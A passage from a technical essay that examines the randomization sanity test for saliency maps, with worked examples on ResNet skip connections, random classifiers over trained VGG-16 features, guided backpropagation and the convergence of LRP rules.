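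| Whole network before | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Randomized layer | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Whole network after | 3.6 | 1.6 | 5.2 |

The exact contributions change from (4.5, 0.5) to (3.6, 1.6). The first pixel ranks above the second both times, so the rank correlation is 1 and a correct explanation fails the test. The cosine similarity is also high, at 0.95.

A method that left out the skip route would return (0.5, −0.5) for the trained network and (−0.4, 0.6) after randomization. Its ranking reverses, so it passes the test, but its scores for the trained network add up to 0, so they account for none of the output of 5. Binder and colleagues predict that trying to score better on the test would make explanations less faithful, either by dropping the constant part in this way or by adding noise. They are particularly concerned about researchers tuning an attribution method's settings while measuring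 its score on the test.

Although the output rose by only 4%, the first pixel's share of it fell from 90% to 69%, so a correct explanation did change and would pass a test that counted any change in the scores. The argument therefore shows that a faithful map need not change *substantially*, but not that it can stay the same. That would require a layer whose weights make no difference for the image, for example because a later ReLU blocks the layer's contribution both before and after randomization.

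### Where the split breaks down

B is constant only if the layers above the block process the skip connection's values the same way after randomization. Suppose a unit receives 2 from the skip connection and 1 from the weighted path, and passes on 3. If the randomized path supplies −3 instead, the sum is −1 and the ReLU returns 0, so the skip connection's contribution disappears. Binder and colleagues require their linear approximation to hold for small changes in the input, but the split works only if it also holds for large changes in the weights.

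The size of the random weights matters too. If the layer's new weights in the example were ten times larger, at (−4, 6), the whole network's contributions would be (0, 7). The ranking would reverse, and a correct explanation would pass. By choosing how to draw the weights, the person running the test therefore decides how much of the original output can survive.

By this argument, skip connections force every linear method, including the plain gradient, to keep part of its map, so they cannot by themselves explain why gradient maps change more than LRP maps. One possible reason is that a component can have little effect on the output but a large effect on the gradient. Suppose the output is the sum of B(x) = 5x and A(x) = 0.01 sin(1000x). A never moves the output by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −10 and 10 while B's stays at 5. Randomizing A would then leave the output almost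 unchanged but transform the gradient. This is the shattering problem again, so similar logits do not guarantee similar gradients.

Guided backpropagation, the method that the 2018 test most clearly rejected, is not linear. Suppose an active ReLU below the block receives a backward signal of 2 from the weighted path and −3 from the skip connection. If the two parts are explained separately, guided backpropagation keeps the 2 and discards the −3, for a total of 2. If they are explained together, the signals add up to −1, which guided backpropagation discards, leaving 0. The split therefore can't be used directly to defend this method. Nor could it overturn the single-layer results on Inception v3, which has no additive skip connections.

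### More than one layer

The experiment covers one architecture, three photographs and four layers, which Binder and colleagues randomized one at a time. Randomizing more layers destroys more of the output. As a rough illustration, suppose that the 16 blocks contribute equal and unrelated shares of the variation among the logits, and that randomizing a block replaces its share with an unrelated one of the same size. After k blocks, the correlation with the original logits would be

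(16 − k) / 16

or 0.94 after one block, 0.5 after eight and 0 after all sixteen. In a real network the correlation would probably fall faster, because each block also processes what the lower ones produce.

Top-down randomization removes the constant part much sooner because it starts with the final layer, which turns the network's features into class logits and has no skip connection around it. Binder and colleagues randomized this layer first when they compared LRP and guided backpropagation with gradient methods on a ResNet-50, so from the first step every path to a logit ran through random weights. The ResNet-34 result therefore cannot explain the poor scores of LRP and guided backpropagation in that comparison. Trained features still reached the random classifier, but an explanation based on them needs a separate argument.

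Hedström and colleagues repeat the point about skip connections in their 2024 paper, citing Binder and colleagues. They conclude that faithful methods may not show large changes when only the top layers are random. They propose randomizing from the input upwards or comparing maps only after randomizing the whole network. Full randomization removes the trained part of the output, but it is again open to Yona and Greenfeld's objection that the architecture alone can direct a random network towards the same object.

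### Scoring only the randomized part

Binder and colleagues suggest another remedy in their conclusion, which is to identify the constant component and leave it out of the comparison. In a residual network, this would mean excluding the part of the explanation that passes through the skip connection. The two-pixel example would then compare (0.5, −0.5) with (−0.4, 0.6), so a correct explanation would pass the test and an edge detector would still fail it.

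With this repair, the test loses much of its appeal, which is that anyone can apply it to any network and any attribution method. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that such refinements depend on the architecture and so lose "the universality of the original randomization test". In the preprint, they add that the refinements are difficult to define formally.

Some methods also cannot produce the necessary partial map. LRP can follow one route through a block, but LIME and KernelSHAP use only the network's inputs and outputs, so a tester would have to build a separate function for the randomized component and explain that instead. The result would also concern a map that users never see, since their map includes the skip connection. If a tester has already randomized the final classifier, the logit has no constant component left to exclude, so the repaired test would be the same as the original.

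### Networks that nobody deploys

Binder and colleagues also object that nobody would deploy a randomized network. They find it unclear which practical property of a trained model the test is supposed to measure.

The defence is that a test does not have to imitate normal use. An engineer can check a voltmeter by disconnecting the battery from a circuit. If the needle stays up, the meter is faulty, even though nobody runs the circuit in that state. Adebayo and colleagues similarly argued that a method which ignores the weights cannot help with debugging.

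If an explanation stays the same after a layer is randomized, that suggests a faulty explanation method only if nothing else preserves the network's output. A skip connection can preserve much of that output after the layer has lost its trained weights. The reasoning from debugging may therefore hold for the weights as a whole but not for every layer separately.

The two objections also conflict, so a critic can hardly make both at full strength about the same network. If the logits of a partly randomized ResNet-34 remain close to the originals, the network is fairly similar to one that people would use, and its maps are relevant to how a method behaves in practice. But then there is less reason to expect a faithful map to change. If randomization destroys the output, it is fairer to expect a large change, but the network no longer resembles anything in use.

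The relevance objection is more serious when researchers use the test to rank explanation methods than when they use it to reject them. A method that returns an edge map for every network cannot explain the deployed one. But if two methods both respond to the weights, the size of their responses to an implausible network is little evidence of which one explains the deployed network better.

### Scaling the change in the map by the change in the model

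Given this objection, an obvious improvement to the test is to judge the change in the map relative to the change in the model. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) treats sensitivity to the parameters as necessary for faithfulness, but it also lists robustness to small parameter changes among the criteria that a faithful method must meet. These requirements are compatible only if there is a way to decide which changes are small. Randomizing a layer of ResNet-34 is a large change when measured by the number of weights affected, but a much smaller one when measured by the difference in logits.

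Dividing the change in the map by the change in the logit would not work well. In the two-pixel example, the scores change by 0.9 and 1.1, for a total of 2.0, while the output changes by 0.2, so the ratio is 10 even though the explanation is correct. If the random weights had been (−0.5, 0.5), the output would have stayed at exactly 5 and the ratio would have been undefined.

Hedström and colleagues' 2024 experiments come closer to a direct comparison. As they randomized each network from the input upwards, they plotted the entropy of the maps beside the entropy of the network's class probabilities, which measures how uncertain the network is. They used the network's curve as a guide to how an ideal explanation's complexity should change. None of the attribution methods reproduced that curve, and Hedström and colleagues concluded that all of them underperform in absolute terms.

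That conclusion is too strong, because even a faithful map's entropy need not rise as a network becomes less certain. The output curve is also only a visual reference and does not enter the Efficient MPRT score, so the score does not correct for a network whose output changed little.

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) propose a broader evaluation, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness, in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*. It centres on how well explanations align with the model and has no pass threshold. They argue that current practice overlooks the geometry of what a model has learned and the non-linear mappings in both the model and the space of explanations. Their proposal addresses the same gap as the output-change objection, but anyone measuring alignment still has to decide which differences between models should count.

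It is simpler to check each map against its own network, as infidelity does. Shanklin and colleagues describe a map φ as a prediction that the output will fall by φ · (x − x′) when an altered copy x′ replaces the input x.

In the two-pixel example, blacking out the first pixel lowers the randomized network's output by 3.6, and blacking out the second lowers it by 1.6. The correct scores, (3.6, 1.6), predict both drops exactly. A method that still returned (4.5, 0.5) after the randomization would have squared errors of 0.81 and 1.21. Both methods get the same failing rank correlation of 1, but their infidelity differs.

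Dividing the error by the average squared change in each network's output would help with the scale problem in Kokhlikyan and colleagues' infidelity figures. Researchers would still have to choose x′, so the disagreement over replacement pixels that affects occlusion tests would still apply.

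## A randomized classifier on top of intact lower layers

VGG-16 has no skip connections, so every signal must pass through its randomized layers. Binder and colleagues argue that a correct explanation can still keep part of its shape there, because top-down randomization reaches the lowest layers last. Until then, a classifier with random weights runs on top of lower layers that are still trained, and it can use only what those layers pass on.

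Adebayo and colleagues had divided networks the same way in their workshop paper and conjectured that attribution maps depend mostly on the lower layers. They saw this dependence as a weakness of the attribution methods. Binder and colleagues contend that a faithful method has to behave this way to some extent.

### Five random classifiers on the same features

Binder and colleagues took Torchvision's pretrained VGG-16, kept the weights through layer 12, and randomized the rest. (Torchvision numbers ReLUs and pooling steps as separate layers. If they followed its numbering, layer 12 is the sixth of 13 convolutional layers, and 10 of the 16 layers with weights were random.) They did this with five random seeds, producing five different classifiers on top of the same features. They then computed LRP maps of the correct class for the three photographs from their ResNet-34 experiment, labeled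 tench, golf ball and church.

The trained network and the random ones produced maps with much of the same structure. Pixels on the face and hat, the outline of the fish, the contours of the fingers, the flagstick, the ball and the hole had noticeable scores before and after randomization. The surface of the lake, the skin and the grass had low scores both times.

To find out where this structure came from, they also computed a map without a classifier, explaining the sum of the activations at layer 12. The lake, the grass and other uniform surfaces already had low scores in this map, so the lower layers had largely discarded them before any classifier, trained or random, was applied.

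The evidence is visual, as in Yona and Greenfeld's experiments. Binder and colleagues write that the similarity scores stay well above zero, especially for absolute values, but they give no numbers for this experiment. Their list of preserved features also combines positive and negative scores, so it includes pixels that counted for the class before randomization and against it after.

The five seeds would have allowed a useful control, comparing the random classifiers' maps with each other. These classifiers share only the layers below them, so the similarity between their maps shows how much similarity those layers produce by themselves. If the trained network's map were no more similar to the random classifiers' maps than those maps were to each other, the lower layers would account for all of the similarity.

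### What the lower layers ignore

Binder and colleagues write the network as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ stands for the layers that keep their trained weights and g for the layers above them. Randomization changes only g. Their argument has four steps.

1. Suppose φ ignores a pixel, so that changing the pixel leaves φ(x) the same.
2. The upper layers receive only φ(x), so the output cannot depend on that pixel either, whatever g is.
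3. A faithful map gives a score of about zero to a pixel that the network ignores.
4. The pixel therefore scores about zero both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps more similar.

The second step is a matter of logic. Binder and colleagues support the third by pointing out that common attribution methods work this way. Integrated gradients multiplies by the gradient, which is zero for such a pixel, and LRP passes relevance mostly along connections with non-zero weights. Shapley values divide an output among features by averaging what each one adds to every combination of the others, so a feature that never adds anything gets zero.

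A small example shows how much this limits the change in a correct map. Suppose φ responds to the first two of three pixels, with activations of 4 and 3, and does not depend on the third. A trained classifier multiplies these activations by 1 and 0.2, and a random classifier multiplies them by −0.3 and 0.5.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, trained classifier | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
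| Contribution, random classifier | −1.2 | 1.5 | 0 |

The third pixel scores zero both times, but the first two swap order by magnitude and one changes sign. The rank correlation is 0.5 on absolute values and −0.5 on signed scores. The ignored pixels therefore limit how much a faithful map can change, but they do not fix the order of the pixels that the lower layers respond to. A map that stays almost identical under randomization needs further justification.

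The gap between signed and absolute scores also appears in larger maps. Suppose φ ignores 30% of the pixels and the remaining scores are unrelated between the two maps, with random signs. The formula for shared zeros from the dispute over MNIST then gives a rank correlation of about 0.65 for absolute values and about zero for signed scores. Binder and colleagues likewise remark that the similarity is greatest for absolute values.

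The 2023 supplement by Binder, Weber and colleagues gives a reason why some signs might also survive. In a ReLU network whose bias terms are never positive, a method that distributes a positive logit without losing any of it must produce scores that sum to a positive number in every layer, whether the weights are trained or random. But once the final layer has random weights centred on zero, the logit is as likely to be negative as positive, so this applies to only about half of random networks. A positive sum also doesn't guarantee that most of the scores are positive.

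The argument is weakest in its use of the word "ignores", because few pixels in a photograph have no effect on the lower layers. Making one pixel of a grey lake slightly brighter may leave φ(x) almost unchanged, but turning it black would create an edge that the lower layers detect. The gradient at that pixel can therefore be close to zero even though its Shapley value is not.

A pixel that only weakly affects the lower layers can still have a large effect on the output. If the pixel shifts an activation by 0.01 and the classifier multiplies that activation by 100, the output shifts by 1. To extend the argument to such pixels, Binder and colleagues need to show that a random classifier is unlikely to amplify their effects.

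### Large activations under random weights

Their Theorem 2 addresses this for a single neuron. Take a set of large activations X_L and a set of small ones X_S that both feed into the neuron. None of them is negative, and every large activation is at least K times as large as every small one. Draw the neuron's weights independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. If the large activations make a positive total contribution, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is no more than

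(1/π) · arctan(√(|X_S| / |X_L|) / K)

where |X_S| and |X_L| are the numbers of activations in the two sets.

| Large activations are at least | Equal numbers | Nine small for each large |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as large | 14.8% | 31.3% |
| 10 times as large | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| 100 times as large | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The proof in the supplement starts from the fact that a sum of activations with normally distributed weights is itself normally distributed. Its mean is zero and its variance is proportional to the sum of the squared activations. The ratio of two such independent sums follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, whose width here is

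√(Σ x_s² / Σ x_l²)

The small set can match the large one only if this ratio is at least 1. No small activation exceeds 1/K of any large one, so the width is at most √(|X_S| / |X_L|) / K, and a narrower curve has less of its area above 1. The theorem gives the result as the exact probability, but the proof establishes an upper bound. The true probability is lower whenever most members of the two sets differ by more than a factor of K.

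The result depends heavily on the condition that the large set contributes a positive amount. Without it, the small set would contribute more half the time, because random weights give the large set a negative total as often as a positive one. A large negative contribution still affects the output, so comparing the sizes of the two contributions regardless of sign is fairer. When the large activations are ten times the small ones, this doubles the bounds, to 6.3% for equal numbers of each and 18.6% for nine small activations per large one.

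### From activations to pixels

The theorem is about how much activations contribute to a neuron. Binder and colleagues connect these contributions to attribution scores through a property they call monotonicity. Suppose two inputs feed the same neuron and no other, both contribute positively, and the neuron has a positive score. If the first input contributes at least as much as the second, its score must be at least as large as the second's in absolute value. They prove this property for gradient × input, Shapley values and LRP-β, a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately.

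They conclude that regions with large activations in the last trained layer will probably dominate the explanation after randomization too. The conclusion is plausible, but the theorem does not quite establish it. The theorem compares totals in which positive and negative contributions cancel, whereas the conclusion is about totals of absolute scores. For example, with 100 activations of 10 and 2,000 activations of 1, the theorem's bound is 13.4%, but the absolute contributions of the small activations will almost certainly add up to about twice those of the large ones.

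Each small activation still contributes only about a tenth as much as a large one, so the map would look brightest where the activations are large. A footnote covers averages instead of totals, which is closer to what a viewer sees. For averages, having many small activations lowers the bound instead of raising it. With nine small activations for each one ten times as large, the bound falls to 1.1%.

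The methods that satisfy monotonicity are not the same as those that scored badly on the randomization test. The plain gradient does not satisfy it, because its score for an input to a neuron depends on the weight and the signal from above but not on the size of the activation. That may be one reason gradient maps change so much. Gradient × input satisfies it, yet it also changed more than the LRP variants when Binder and colleagues compared them. Guided backpropagation, which changed very little, is not covered by their proof. Like the gradient, it uses an activation only to check whether a ReLU is on.

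Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem and the argument built on it hold for a single neuron, and they rely on the VGG-16 maps as evidence that whole networks behave similarly. In a random convolutional layer, the variance of a unit's value before the ReLU is proportional to the sum of the squared activations it receives, so strong regions tend to stay strong. But each further layer draws on a wider area of the image, which blurs the pattern.

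### Estimates from trained networks

Binder and colleagues also estimated the bound for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. They ran 1,000 ImageNet photographs through each network and collected the activations from every layer. They compared the top 5%, 10% or 15% of activations with a bottom group that ranged from the lowest 10% to the lowest 50%. They took K from the cut-off values and the ratio of small to large activations from the group sizes. For example, if the top 5% were at least ten times the median, the bound for that group against the bottom half would be 9.7%.

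They present the results as plots and describe the probabilities as "rather low". In some layers of ResNet-50, the curves are almost flat at zero because at least half of the activations are close to zero. In most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, at least 30% of the activations are zero. A zero activation contributes nothing, whatever the weights, so these layers support the argument even without the theorem.

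However, these comparisons all leave out the middle of the distribution, which is at least 35% of the activations. They also combine all positions and channels in a layer. The large activations could therefore be in a few channels at every position in the image, with small activations in the other channels. The theorem would then predict which channels dominate the output but not which regions, and a map would have no bright and dark areas to preserve. To support the claim about regions, Binder and colleagues would have had to compare the total activation at different positions.

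### When every layer is random

Both arguments depend on trained lower layers, but by the end of the test those layers have been randomized too. Guided backpropagation still failed at that point in 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues reported that its maps showed "no change regardless of model degradation". Intact features cannot explain a similarity that persists after randomization has destroyed them, so for guided backpropagation this result is a better reply to Binder and colleagues than any objection to the theorem's scope.

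The ResNet-50 comparison by Binder and colleagues does not weaken this reply, because the network apparently kept its first trained filters throughout. They stopped randomizing after the 16 blocks, and Torchvision's ResNet-50 has another convolutional layer before those.

They could still argue, with Yona and Greenfeld, that a random network responds to the same parts of an image as a trained one. For guided backpropagation, though, there is a more specific explanation. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analyzed a small random network in which filters w_i scan the patches y_j of an image and a final layer combines the results into logits:

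f_k(x) = Σ_i Σ_j V_ijk · ReLU(w_i · y_j)

The backward pass for a patch adds up the filters active on it, each multiplied by its final-layer weight V_ijk. A random filter is active if it points roughly in the same direction as the patch. Averaging many active filters cancels their components at right angles to the patch and leaves the component along it. The average is therefore proportional to y_j/‖y_j‖, the patch scaled to unit length.

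For the plain gradient, the weights V_ijk are positive and negative equally often, so the copies of the patch cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals, so the copies add up. Putting the patches back in place approximately recovers the image, whichever logit the map is supposed to explain.

Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours are needed for an error below 0.1. In their experiments, 256 random filters of 7 by 7 pixels were enough to make a cat recognizable. A fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced only noise, because each unit has to match the whole image instead of a small patch.

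This analysis also shows that the recovered image cannot correctly explain the random network. Two logits have separate random weights in the final layer, so a patch that raises one may lower the other, yet guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for both. A faithful method would show the difference, even if both maps highlighted the same object.

### What guided backpropagation depends on

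Nie and colleagues also ran an experiment much like Binder and colleagues' VGG-16 test, but with guided backpropagation. They loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left the layers above random. Guided backpropagation filtered out more of the image as more convolutional layers had trained weights. When the trained weights extended up to the first layer of the fifth and last convolutional block, the maps hardly differed from those of the fully trained network, even though the dense layers were still random.

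They read this as evidence that guided backpropagation does not reflect the network's decision. Binder and colleagues argue that a similar result is partly to be expected from a faithful method. Changing the class being explained helps to decide between these readings, because it changes the classifier while leaving the network's trained weights unchanged. Nie and colleagues found that, across 10,000 ImageNet images, switching between two randomly chosen logits changed guided backpropagation maps far less than gradient maps.

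They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a kind of hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. Shattering may account for some of the change in the gradient maps, but even so, the guided backpropagation maps barely responded to a change in what the network predicted.

Guided backpropagation most likely shows which patches a network's convolutional layers let through, but not how the classifier uses them. This would also explain Yona and Greenfeld's experiments, in which networks learned to ignore one of two objects. The convolutional layers could learn to filter out that object, and a map that depends on those layers would then correctly highlight the other.

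It would also mean that the claim of "no change" is too broad. With random weights, VGG-16 produced a guided backpropagation map with every fine detail of the photograph, while the trained network's map left out much of the background. Images with a plain background have less to filter out, so their trained and random maps should look more alike.

Full randomization therefore supports the case against guided backpropagation as an explanation of a network's decision, but it does not justify ranking methods by top-down randomization. While the lower layers are still trained, a high similarity score may reflect features that any correct map would share. Full randomization addresses this objection only for methods whose maps remain similar after every layer has been randomized.

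### Bottom-up randomization and masks

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* suggests randomizing from the input upwards instead, since this removes the strongly activated features from the start. It offers this only as a possible partial remedy and does not test it. Adebayo and colleagues had already included a cascade in this direction in the appendix of their 2018 paper.

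The order of randomization clearly matters for guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues randomized single layers of VGG-16 and found that randomizing the first convolutional layer made the map blurry. Randomizing a layer in the third block kept the map sharp but included much of the background, while randomizing one in the fifth block kept it sharp with the background removed. Bottom-up randomization would therefore change these maps at the first step, while top-down randomization barely changes them until it reaches the convolutional layers.

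When Hedström and colleagues reversed the order and randomized the lower layers first, the methods' SSIM scores still differed widely. Random lower layers also keep some of the image's structure, and they give the trained layers above them inputs unlike any in training. This takes the network even further from normal use than putting a random classifier on a trained feature extractor.

Binder and colleagues also suggest masking the ignored pixels, which keeps the top-down order of randomization but compares the maps only where the model responds. To find the pixels to keep, they would attribute the activations of an intermediate layer to the input, as in their map for layer 12, and select every pixel with a non-zero score. In the three-pixel example, this removes the third pixel. The other two swap places, so a correct explanation passes the test.

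Finding the mask with an attribution method is partly circular, since the test is supposed to evaluate these methods. Exact zeros are also rare, so the tester must choose a threshold, and the mask changes as randomization moves down the network. Altering each pixel and recording the change in φ(x) would avoid the circularity, but the result would depend on how the pixels were altered, as it does in occlusion tests. A mask also removes only the pixels that don't affect φ(x). Strong and weak activations remain among the rest, so the maps can still resemble each other for the reason given in Theorem 2.

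## Layer-wise relevance propagation: the case for rejection and the defence

Whether layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the randomization test depends on the rule used. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that maps from several popular rules hardly depend on a network's later layers, and concluded that such maps do not explain the network's decisions. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* argues against rejecting LRP on the basis of high similarity scores. Most of its authors had helped to develop LRP, so they knew the method well but also had a stake in it.

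### How the rules share out a score

Every rule starts from the logit of one class and works backwards. When neuron j has the score R_j, the rule divides that score among the inputs that feed the neuron. Let z_ij be the contribution of input i to neuron j, which is the input's activation times the weight between them. The basic rule (LRP-0 or LRP-z) divides the score in proportion to these contributions:

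R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

The ε rule adds a small number to the denominator, so that the shares do not explode when positive and negative contributions almost cancel.

The αβ rule handles positive contributions z⁺ and negative contributions z⁻ separately:

R_i = Σ_j (α · z⁺_ij / Σ_k z⁺_kj − β · z⁻_ij / Σ_k z⁻_kj) · R_j

The condition α − β = 1 keeps the total score the same. Binder and colleagues write the same rule with 1 + β in place of α. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes negative contributions, and this version is called α1β0 or z⁺.

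The γ rule uses the basic formula but first enlarges the positive weights, replacing each weight w with w + γw⁺. A γ of 0 gives the basic rule. If the activations are not negative, a very large γ gives practically the same result as α1β0.

Take a layer with three inputs and one output neuron. The inputs contribute 4, 1 and −3, so the neuron's value is 2, and its score is also 2.

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
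|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| α1β0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| α2β1 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −2 |
| γ = 1 | 2.29 | 0.57 | −0.86 |

Every row adds up to 2. The basic rule returns the contributions themselves. Removing the third input would raise the neuron's value from 2 to 5, but α1β0 gives that input a score of 0.

In a ReLU network without bias terms, the basic rule produces the same map as gradient × input. Suppose the score of an active neuron equals its activation times the gradient of the logit at that neuron, R_j = a_j g_j. The activation a_j is also the sum of the neuron's contributions, so it cancels the denominator and leaves

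R_i = a_i Σ_j w_ij g_j

This is the input's activation times its gradient, and the same step repeats down to the pixels. In such a network, halving every pixel also halves every logit, so the gradient stays constant between a black image and x. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero therefore gives the same map. The ε rule also gives this map when ε is negligible. With ε = 1, the scores in the example would be 2.67, 0.67 and −2, and a third of the total would be lost.

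Practitioners often use different rules in different layers. For their VGG-16 maps, Binder and colleagues used the basic rule in the dense layers and the γ rule in the convolutional layers, with γ decaying from 1.0 to 0.01. For their ResNet-34 maps, they used the ε rule in the dense layer and the αβ rule in the convolutional ones.

### The tests by Sixt and colleagues

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers on CIFAR-10, using 200 validation images. They tried the basic rule and the αβ rule with settings α1β0, α2β1 and α5β4. They also tested deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation, which use the z⁺ rule, as well as PatternAttribution, DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation and two methods related to guided backpropagation.

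Under top-down randomization of VGG-16, one group of methods produced maps that changed, while the other group's SSIM stayed close to 1 even after some convolutional layers were random. The methods split into the same two groups on ResNet-50. DeepLIFT was the only modified form of backpropagation to pass. The basic LRP rule also passed, but Sixt and colleagues count it as a gradient method.

Randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed every sign in an α1β0 map, because a random logit can be negative. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared each map with both the original and its negative, and kept the higher SSIM. This was sensible, because a sign-reversed map is still closely related to the original.

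They also confirmed a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 code that had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical for the early layers. The bug weakens the 2018 report that guided backpropagation showed no change even under full randomization, and therefore also weakens the reply to Binder and colleagues, which relied on that report. Guided backpropagation still fails in the upper layers, because its map stayed identical in the corrected experiment when VGG-16's last layer was randomized.

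### Why the later layers stop mattering

Under α1β0, each layer passes scores down in non-negative shares. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its score to the left neuron below and 30% to the right one, and the second passes 40% to the left and 60% to the right. If every layer uses these shares, two very different ways of dividing the same total score between the neurons become almost identical after a few layers.

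| Layers passed | All score starts on neuron 1 | All score starts on neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |

Each layer shrinks the gap to 30% of its previous size, so it is about 0.000006 after ten layers. If neuron 1 supports "cat" and neuron 2 supports "dog", the two classes end up with practically the same map.

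Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this. The product of a sequence of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix if the sequence itself converges to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. A rank-1 matrix maps every vector to a multiple of the same vector, so once the product is close to rank 1, the last layer can rescale the map or flip its sign but cannot change which pixels stand out. In their simulation of random non-negative matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16, the product reached rank 1, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications.

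Skip connections slow convergence. If 80% of every score in the example passed directly through a skip connection, each layer would shrink the gap only to 86% of its previous size, and 9% of the original gap would remain after 16 layers. Sixt and colleagues still found convergence on ResNet-50, which has skip connections.

To measure convergence, they kept the trained weights and replaced the scores at an upper layer with two sets of random numbers. They passed both sets down through the network and computed the cosine similarity between the results at each lower layer. A value of 1 means that the scores from above no longer affect the direction of the result. Five random vectors for each of the 200 images gave 1,000 paths. Every modified method except the basic rule and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99, though α5β4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. Even on the small six-layer network, the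 median for α1β0 was above 0.999999.

In convolutional layers, they computed the similarity separately at each position in the image. A value near 1 means scores from the layers above cannot change the mix of channels at that position, but they may still change how much score the position receives. When the dense layers also use α1β0, as in their VGG-16 experiment, the distribution of scores across positions converges too.

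Convergence is sometimes correct. In a network with only positive contributions, the basic rule would pass on the same non-negative shares as α1β0, and gradient × input would converge as well. The maps for "cat" and "dog" would be alike because both logits would depend on the pixels in nearly the same proportions. Real networks also have negative contributions, which help to distinguish the classes. The α1β0 rule leaves these out, so its maps converge even when the logits depend on the pixels in different proportions.

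SplitLRP, the method in *Hidden Monotonicity*, shows how this can happen. It rewrites a trained network as the difference between two networks with non-negative weights, f = g − h, and applies LRP to them. If two classes differ only by a small gap between a large g and a large h, a map of g or h alone will hardly show that gap. This may be why SplitLRP's maps kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 when the last three layers were random. On VGG-16, its highest score fell on the labelled object in 87% of cases, compared with 46% for random maps. But on selectivity, a measure based on removing the highest-ranked parts first, it scored 5.17, worse than random maps (3.57) and LRP with γ = 0.25 (3.19), where lower is better. SplitLRP's maps came from a late, coarse layer, which may explain some of its poor selectivity, since the similarly coarse Grad-CAM++ scored 5.96.

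### Rules and methods that escape

DeepLIFT provides the best evidence that the loss of negative contributions causes the convergence. It tracks positive and negative scores separately but lets each affect the other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction and changed nothing else, DeepLIFT converged too.

Including some negative scores is not enough to prevent convergence, since the common setting α2β1 still converged. The much larger weights of α5β4 partly prevented it on VGG-16 but made the maps noisier, and on ResNet-50 even this setting converged considerably. Methods that use the ordinary gradient, such as integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, avoid the problem, as do methods that treat the network as a black box.

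LRP's developers had already begun to recommend mixtures of rules, so Sixt and colleagues tested a mixture as well as α1β0 throughout. It used the basic rule in the dense layers and α1β0 or α2β1 in the convolutional ones. Randomizing the weights of VGG-16 did change the maps, but it seemed mostly to brighten or darken regions of the same underlying picture. The dense layers could redistribute the score between regions, but the convolutional layers below determined which details appeared within them.

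The mixture did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer. The network's last convolutional layers work on a 7 by 7 grid, so a few 3 by 3 filters are enough to mix scores across the whole grid.

### Whether the defence answers the diagnosis

Binder and colleagues cite Sixt and colleagues only for the proposal to discard methods with high SSIM, and do not discuss convergence. They mainly argue that similarity scores should not be used to rank methods and that a correct map may keep some similarity after randomization. Both points are right, but neither accounts for the evidence against α1β0.

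Noise might give a gradient map an undeservedly low SSIM, but it does not explain why an α1β0 map gets an SSIM close to 1, since a correct map without noise should still change when the classifier changes. Pixels that the intact lower layers ignore keep a score of zero, but the scores of the other pixels should still change relative to one another.

The experiment with random scores is harder to answer, because the network keeps its trained weights throughout. Propagating two random vectors back from an upper layer in effect explains two different quantities that the network could compute from that layer. If those quantities depend on the pixels differently, a faithful method should return different maps.

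Binder and colleagues would still allow a yes-or-no test of whether randomization affects the map at all. In the preprint, they object only to using the score to choose between two methods that pass, so one could still reject a method that fails, as Sixt and colleagues did. In the accepted version, they object more broadly to using it to discriminate between methods. A yes-or-no test also needs a threshold, because a map that has almost converged still changes in its last decimal places.

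The two groups tested mostly different rules. Sixt and colleagues did not test the γ rule, which Binder and colleagues used for VGG-16. That rule keeps some negative shares, so the theorem about non-negative matrices does not cover it. The closest match is between the mixture that Sixt and colleagues tested on ResNet-50 and the similar mixture that Binder and colleagues used on ResNet-34. When Binder and colleagues randomized a layer in the last block of ResNet-34, the whole map barely changed. They attributed this to the skip connection, but convergence in the layers below would also keep the map similar.

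In that experiment, the part of the map that came through the weighted path changed strongly, so some information from the randomized layer reached the pixels. This counts against complete convergence. The information may have changed the brightness of whole regions, as in the VGG-16 mixture, or the details within them. Passing random scores down through the same ResNet-34 would help show which.

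The strong results of LRP on the occlusion test do not necessarily apply to α1β0 either. One of the rules behind them sets β separately for each neuron, by requiring that the ratio of negative to positive scores match the ratio of negative to positive contributions. If the positive contributions add up to P and the negative ones to −N, the solution is

β = N / (P − N)

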